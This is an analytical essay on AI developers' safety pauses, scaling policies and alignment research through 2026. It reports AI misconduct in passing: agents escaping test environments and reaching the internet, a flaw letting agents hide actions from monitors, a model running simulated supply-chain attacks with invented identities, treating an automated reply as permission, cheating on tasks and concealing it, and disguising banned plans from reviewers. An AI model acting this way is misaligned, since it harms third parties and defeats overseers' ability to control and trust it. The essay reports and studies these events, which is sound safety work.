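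Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that these are medians from wide ranges, and that they generously assume the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's figures come from the same organisation's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm his. On either estimate, the delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

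## Do developers pause when a result is positive?

Amodei's waiting period would halt some work for a fixed time whatever the tests found. Safety frameworks make the halt conditional instead. If a result is positive, the developer promises to wait until the safeguards are ready. In the autumn of 2023, when only Anthropic had published such a promise, people worried about AI were already arguing over its value.

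### The argument in 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what an RSP should contain, but METR expected such voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that anyone campaigning for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to get that condition into RSPs. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which he considered unrealistic because companies would have to give up something they already had. Under an RSP, they would give up only what they might build later.

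Hubinger also explained how a commitment to pause could shift resources to safety research. Suppose a company promises not to scale past the point where a model might be able to take over until it understands the model well enough to rule out deception. Once it reaches that point, it cannot scale further without a breakthrough in reading models' internals, so it has a strong reason to move people and money from scaling to that research. Hubinger also wanted governments to make such commitments compulsory. He thought that if 80 percent of companies had committed to safety standards and the rest kept scaling without them, the solution would be obvious to any government.

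Paul Christiano, who had been helping to refine the idea, was more cautious in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. He considered continuing defensible only because the current risk was fairly low, and only for a developer with a good enough plan to detect and react to rising risk. He thought a good policy would list specific conditions for a pause, even though the aim was never to meet them. He guessed that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1 percent risk of extinction.

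Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, thought the whole approach was badly designed. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he pointed out that other dangerous industries begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. US regulators, for example, require a nuclear reactor design to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Unless the acceptable risk is stated as a number, nobody can show that the safeguards are good enough to end a pause.

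Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue with a dangerous system if it thinks less responsible companies would otherwise get ahead. He expected every developer to see itself as responsible, so the clause would cancel the commitment whenever it mattered. He also said that companies' track record suggested they wouldn't adopt ambitious policies without government intervention.

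In a comment under Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether weak early policies would make stronger laws easier to pass, and he expected many chances to improve the law as AI became more important to the economy. A reviewer who returned to Hubinger's own post in early 2025 was less hopeful, and saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt a reasonable policy soon. The reviewer thought the post's title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies that regulators enforced.

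Neither Hubinger nor Christiano claimed that voluntary promises would be enough. But until a law requires developers to stop, the detection-first strategy depends mostly on those promises, and we can now judge them by several positive results.

### What followed each positive result

The table lists four cases in which a developer treated a model as having reached a threshold, or said it couldn't rule this out.

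| Model | What triggered the response | What the developer halted | For how long | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model met its ASL-3 threshold for help with weapons | No halt announced; released with ASL-3 safeguards | None announced | Users could test the refusals, but not the security of the weights |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution | No halt announced; released with extra safeguards | None announced | Users could test the refusals |
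| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution | No halt announced; released with extra safeguards | None announced | Users could test the refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, then confirmed it | Internal work that didn't meet new security rules, and parts of development and release | Several weeks, and longer for some work | Anyone could see the release date, but only OpenAI could confirm the internal halts |

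For the first three models, the developer announced the positive result and released the model on the same day. The frameworks allowed this, because they call for a delay only if the safeguards aren't ready, and the companies said theirs were. OpenAI had also prepared publicly for the biology threshold. In June 2025, the month before it released ChatGPT agent, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and working with outside experts as its models approached the High level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

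But outsiders can learn very little about whether the company would have waited from a result that becomes public on release day. They can't tell whether Anthropic held Claude Opus 4 back for a month while it finished the safeguards, or set the release date first and then judged the safeguards good enough to release on time.

The public learned of a delay to an earlier Anthropic model only because a reporter had access to the company. In February 2025, members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says he told the team to take the time it needed for testing, although rivals were about to release models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded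 the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful.

This is evidence that a safety team could stop a launch, but the delay lasted less than a week and ended with a negative result. If a week's delay was painful, the promise to wait months after a positive result would be much harder to keep.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's highest threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling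 risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

More testing removed the doubt. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file.

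On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest rating in its framework. In the same announcement, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and the rollout to selected organisations began two days later. The rating therefore delayed the model by weeks and limited who could use its hacking skills, but it didn't keep the model from the public.

Whether that was the right decision depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's best new evidence came from a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks, but they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehavior and still engage in another.

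### Pauses that no capability threshold triggered

Most of the halts in 2026 had other causes. Some followed an incident or a test of behaviour, and others were precautions.

| Developer and date | What triggered the halt | What stopped | For how long | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Hugging Face break-in and early results from Astra | Some model use in research; reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks for the models meant for release; until 28 August for the largest run | Only OpenAI |
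| Anthropic, summer | Alignment and security concerns | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the environments | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release | Shelved | Anyone could see that it didn't come out, but not why |
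| Anthropic, autumn | Filters against misuse fell short of the company's standard | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | Anyone could see whether new models came out |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Evaluators working inside the company, if they can see the training records |

Meta also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

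OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in its first halt, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon opened a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

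OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer, while it trained smaller models to check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This is close to what Hubinger described in 2023, because OpenAI had to spend time and money meeting a condition for resuming. But OpenAI wrote the condition during the halt and decided for itself when it had met it.

Events in September suggest that OpenAI had resumed training too early. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted frontier training again and used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, an exercise it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI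 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly weak assurance, since agents that had organised an attack on another company were capable of more than trivial exploits. The 11 days were still productive, because some of the flaws were previously unknown and were in software OpenAI was already using. The company had probably been training models with those weaknesses in place since August.

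Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI described the exercise and the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported new vulnerabilities from a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

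OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer giving up a product because of a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists it in a timeline of the year's incidents and says OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. The problem was the model's behaviour, which the original capability thresholds didn't measure. A developer that watched only for new dangerous skills might have released it, since OpenAI had already released a model at its highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI continued the product line, though, and later produced GPT-6.2 Astra.

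### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a halt like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. Some news reports treated three decisions as one. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, because the classifiers that screen conversations for misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address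 security*, quotes Amodei calling the release and internal delays "costly".

The release pause is the closest of these to an if-then commitment, because Anthropic tested a safeguard, found it inadequate and held models back. The pretraining delay has no such trigger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

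Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports his view, because losing six weeks of work would mean losing about as much progress as losing 12 weeks would have then. But the delay affects only pretraining, so the announcement leaves Anthropic free to give its existing models more reinforcement learning, which produced much of the industry's recent progress.

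How Anthropic uses the pause matters at least as much as how long it lasts. Scripps News reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects, and building computing systems that protect model weights better. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. They could confirm that pretraining hasn't started, and perhaps that the staff have moved. No outsider had comparable access during OpenAI's summer pause.

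### How the promises changed

OpenAI's 2023 framework barred further development of any model that still scored Critical after safeguards. Under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI assesses a model's capability separately from its safeguards. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

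The rules therefore still include a halt, but OpenAI can end it by writing a standard and deciding that it meets that standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Some work continued in August under stricter controls, while OpenAI was still defining its security requirements for frontier research. On a strict reading of the 2025 wording, development should have stopped completely until OpenAI had defined those requirements. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that work under the new controls was safe enough.

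In August, OpenAI also said it would revise the framework again to better cover training and internal use. The revision is sensible, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any decision about release. But OpenAI announced it in the same month that a model first approached the framework's highest level.

Anthropic made the larger change. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's reasoning that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead. This is almost exactly the white knight clause that Campos had warned about. He noted in 2023 that Anthropic's first policy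 contained only a weakened version of it.

The reasoning has some merit, but a company can nearly always name a rival close behind, so a pledge that applies only to a clear leader will rarely apply. The public also can't check the company's estimate of its own lead.

Developers paused more often after the promises weakened. Anthropic abandoned its pledge in February, then later that year halted some training, held back releases and postponed its next model. Break-ins, lawsuits and pressure from employees probably contributed more to these pauses than the frameworks did. The pauses are an encouraging sign of how companies will respond to such trouble, but they give little reason to expect a pause when a test finds a dangerous capability and there has been no publicity or break-in.

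### Were safeguards the promise all along?

Defenders say that critics are wrong to judge the frameworks by the number of pauses. Developers committed to having safeguards in place, and to pausing only if they didn't. A developer that prepares its safeguards early and never pauses has therefore kept its commitment. The companies say they did this for their 2025 releases.

Defenders can also point to the sacrifices that developers report. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models being monitored. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

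These are the companies' own accounts, and the stock market offers only ambiguous support for them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay. Share prices can move for many reasons on a given day, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. It's welcome if investors reward a pause, but that doesn't prove the company would accept a pause that lowered its share price.

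Critics say the same events show models crossing one threshold after another while development continues. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some of their work, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes this complaint further. It suggests that if people had written triggers for a pause in 2020, before they got used to capable models, they would have included an AI seeming deceptive or misaligned, breaking out of containment in a toy example, or acting as an agent to some degree. AI has done or nearly done all of these, so the essay argues that companies should halt development until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Even if some of the cases are debatable, it argues,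 a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause.

The exercise is a good guard against gradually getting used to danger. Its weakness is that the author chose the triggers after seeing what happened. Someone writing in 2020 might also have listed events that still haven't occurred, and "some degree" of agency now describes many ordinary office tools. Researchers can legitimately learn that an early trigger was too sensitive. The condition for resuming is also very demanding, since safety researchers seldom all agree. In Hubinger's terms, it may be a stop rather than a pause. But the containment trigger remains a good one. In 2020 a toy example would have been alarming, and by 2026 agents had broken out of real test environments and into other companies.

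In the first table, one positive result in four led to an announced halt, and that halt was partial and temporary. This gives a rough figure of 25 percent for the critics' condition. In the invented example, testing was better than stopping immediately only if at least about 70 percent of positive results led to a stop, so 25 percent would be far too low.

However, the example assumed that the developer could make a dangerous model safe only by stopping. If good safeguards work as well as a stop, the relevant figure is the share of positive results that led to either adequate safeguards or a halt. That share could be 100 percent if the safeguards on all four models were adequate, or 25 percent or less if they weren't. Nobody outside the companies can calculate it, because the companies never said how much risk they would accept. Campos's 2023 complaint matters more than whether anyone paused,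 because without a stated limit on risk, outsiders may not be able to tell a release with good safeguards from a broken promise.

Campos asked in 2023 whether any test result could make a company stop for two years. The longest training halt with a published length is Anthropic's, which lasted at least six weeks. No developer has yet faced a positive result that called for safeguards that would take years to build. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't name a test result that would change his mind.

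## Does alignment research keep pace with what the tests find?

A pause gives researchers time, but it doesn't repair a model. If a developer halts training for six weeks and resumes without learning why its model misbehaves, it has only delayed the danger by six weeks. In the invented example, a pause without a second test was worthwhile only if researchers used it to fix a dangerous model at least about two times in three.

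Shelving a product has the same limitation. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had to learn how to train a successor that stays within its authorised scope. Moving staff to alignment work, as Anthropic has done during its delay, helps only if those staff find methods that work.

### Stopping the user and stopping the model

Safety frameworks mostly specify safeguards meant to stop dangerous people from misusing the model, such as filters, refusals and secure weights. When OpenAI set out the safeguards Astra would need, it listed a separate route to serious harm, in which the model itself takes unauthorised actions.

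Filters and refusals are much less useful against that, because an AI agent working inside a company already has accounts, tools and permission to run code, and it can do damage without anyone asking it to. Developers can isolate the agent and monitor it, but this only contains its behaviour, and the monitoring has to keep working as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

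### Why alignment may always be catching up

Some people in AI safety think alignment research will stay behind however good the tests are, because the research also makes AI more capable. They argue that to give a model the right goals, researchers need to understand its inner workings, which will probably be a mess of accidents and shortcuts. Understanding these would reveal inefficiencies as well as flaws in the model's goals, and the inefficiencies are easier to fix. Capabilities would therefore improve first, somebody would build a stronger model, and alignment researchers would have to start on that one.

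Paul Christiano, who has spent much of his career on alignment, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that helped make ChatGPT possible.

The pessimists also argue that officials deciding which company may proceed would hear many rival claims of safety, with no settled theory to help them choose. They add that whatever theory the officials relied on would have to work the first time a model had a real chance to seize power, a situation no laboratory test can fully reproduce. The pessimists would rather stop development altogether than pause it to give alignment researchers more time.

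The usual reply is that stronger models are better to study and can help with the research. AI is certainly doing more research than it was. According to Inc. Russia, which covered a letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, Claude did most of the work in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's researchers each directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Most of these figures are the developers' own estimates. They also cover research in general, and alignment benefits only if companies assign the agents to it.

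The letter also warns that agents may produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to check the work with other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. AISI's leaders had no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would keep stronger models under control, though they acknowledged not knowing when or by how much progress would speed up.

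### Ten failures that AI agents could reduce

The best evidence that AI can help with alignment comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, publicly available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
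| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
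| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator for a score. The agents could build on one another's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

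The score measured how much the new method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. For example, a method that closed 90, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 33 percent, although the ordinary average is 47. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

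The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through long simulated scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. On the seven failures those ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost around $130 at about $4 an hour each, plus the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat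 better than it was. The comparison is stronger evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply than that they have better ones.

A smaller experiment came closer to what developers will need, a weaker model that can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 2,400 examples raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been working towards that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

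These results count against the strongest form of the catching-up argument, because the agents improved behaviour without a more capable model. However, developers could also use the same agents to raise scores on capability benchmarks. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the harder failures may appear only in tasks that take days, which would make testing for them much slower.

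The agents mitigated sycophancy but did not eliminate it. In comparison runs, the full team closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that taught OpenAI's agents to look for forbidden routes.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

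### A failure that became more common

In September 2026, AISI reported a worsening failure in OpenAI's models, which carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people install. Testers asked models to complete a hacking exercise and watched whether they attacked anything outside it. They used Petri, in which other language models simulated every system and person involved, so no real attack could take place. They switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would try to do.

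Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

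Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it is a weak safeguard if the model will accept an automated reply in place of a person's approval.

AISI's main doubt was whether Astra behaved differently because it noticed the simulation. This doubt is less reassuring because AISI has separately disclosed an incident in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests. AISI investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

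In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, in line with its clean record in the test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can improve on one failure and get worse on a related one. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

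Cheating is also hard to train away. AISI found in July that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed remedies.

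### Research without a score to improve

An evaluator always gave Chen's agents a number that measured their progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked agents to answer the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The papers' original authors graded what the agents wrote.

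The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

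In this experiment, detecting problems was much easier than fixing them. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they identified many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

The main agents in both studies ran on Opus 4.8, so much of the difference between success and failure probably came from the task. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures. Even so, the evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the answers. Neither question was chosen as a test of alignment research, and developers have released stronger models since.

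In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry less about research that visibly fails than about research that looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither people nor AI systems notice. The hidden error is more dangerous because a developer that wrongly believes it has a solution will resume when it could have kept its model paused. Such errors can occur even if the AI researchers are honest, because much of alignment involves judgements that are hard to check.

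### Does testing draw effort away from alignment?

The guess that 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and related policy was not based on data. In February 2026, AISI announced £27 million for its Alignment Project, which had just chosen its first 60 projects. That figure is firmer, but it covers only one programme, so neither figure reliably measures how the field divides its effort between testing and fixing. The programme does show that an organisation known mainly for testing can also fund alignment research.

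The kind of test matters too. Developers already have good reasons to measure capabilities, because high scores attract customers and the results help engineers improve the next model. The tools that testers build to get a model's best performance can also make it more useful. Some safety researchers therefore think that people outside the companies should put more effort into behaviour evaluations, which measure things such as how often a model cheats on a programming task or agrees with a user who is wrong. A company has less reason to publish those figures, especially if they reveal that its interests differ from its users'. Once the figures are public, each company has a reason to avoid having the worst ones.

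The Anthropic study supports this view. The agents could work on deception and jailbreaks because other researchers had already built ways to measure them. They also needed several measures, because improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that worked elsewhere. Testing can therefore direct alignment research, but only towards failures that somebody has already noticed. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve if no benchmark exists, and AISI calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent open problem.

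Testing during training can also make problems easier to fix. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers are investing in tests they can run throughout development to correct weaknesses before release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a Romanian account of an Axios report. A later review found problems in more than 10 percent of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. Alignment researchers can use this finding because it identifies a possible cause of the unwanted behaviour.

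Another proposal is to test the developer's understanding instead of the model's behaviour, because training can counter a model that hides an ability but not one that fakes good conduct. If a model pretends to be bad at a task, testers can train it on that task, which will push it to do better. But a model that pretends to be well behaved already gets good marks, so the training has nothing to correct.

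Under this proposal, a developer would have to show that it knew what kind of model it had produced and why. It might have to find a fault that another team had planted, or remove a behaviour by taking examples out of the training data, which requires knowing which examples caused it. None of the suggested tests is good enough yet. If one were, regulators could require developers to make progress in understanding their models before building stronger ones, and companies that wanted to continue would have to pay for the research.

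### What the time would have to achieve

Researchers may not have to solve the whole alignment problem during a pause. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on how to solve it, suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that it would greatly speed up the remaining research.

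Carlsmith expects that an AI able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research at this level. So developers will probably have a capable enough model before they lose control, but they also have to get it to do the work honestly and well. It might sabotage the research or hide how much it could do. Even a model that did neither might do poor work, because alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to judge the results.

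He is fairly optimistic about automating experiments, since scientists have long experience checking them. He is more worried about automating conceptual work, such as arguments about how a future system would behave, because people check it mainly by thinking hard about it, and experts already disagree. He hopes automated experiments will produce better ways to check the conceptual work.

How much time AI saves in alignment research depends heavily on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining research would take people five years, and AI can do part of it ten times faster. If that part is half of the work, the research still takes 33 months. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another three months, because people would still need two and a half years for the rest. If AI can speed up 90 percent of the work, the total falls to about 11 months.

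Capabilities would keep growing in the meantime, by about 300-fold in 33 months or sevenfold in 11 if they doubled every four months. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important even if AI can do much of the research. Anthropic's six-week delay would cover about 4 percent of the time needed if the research takes 33 months and 12 percent if it takes 11.
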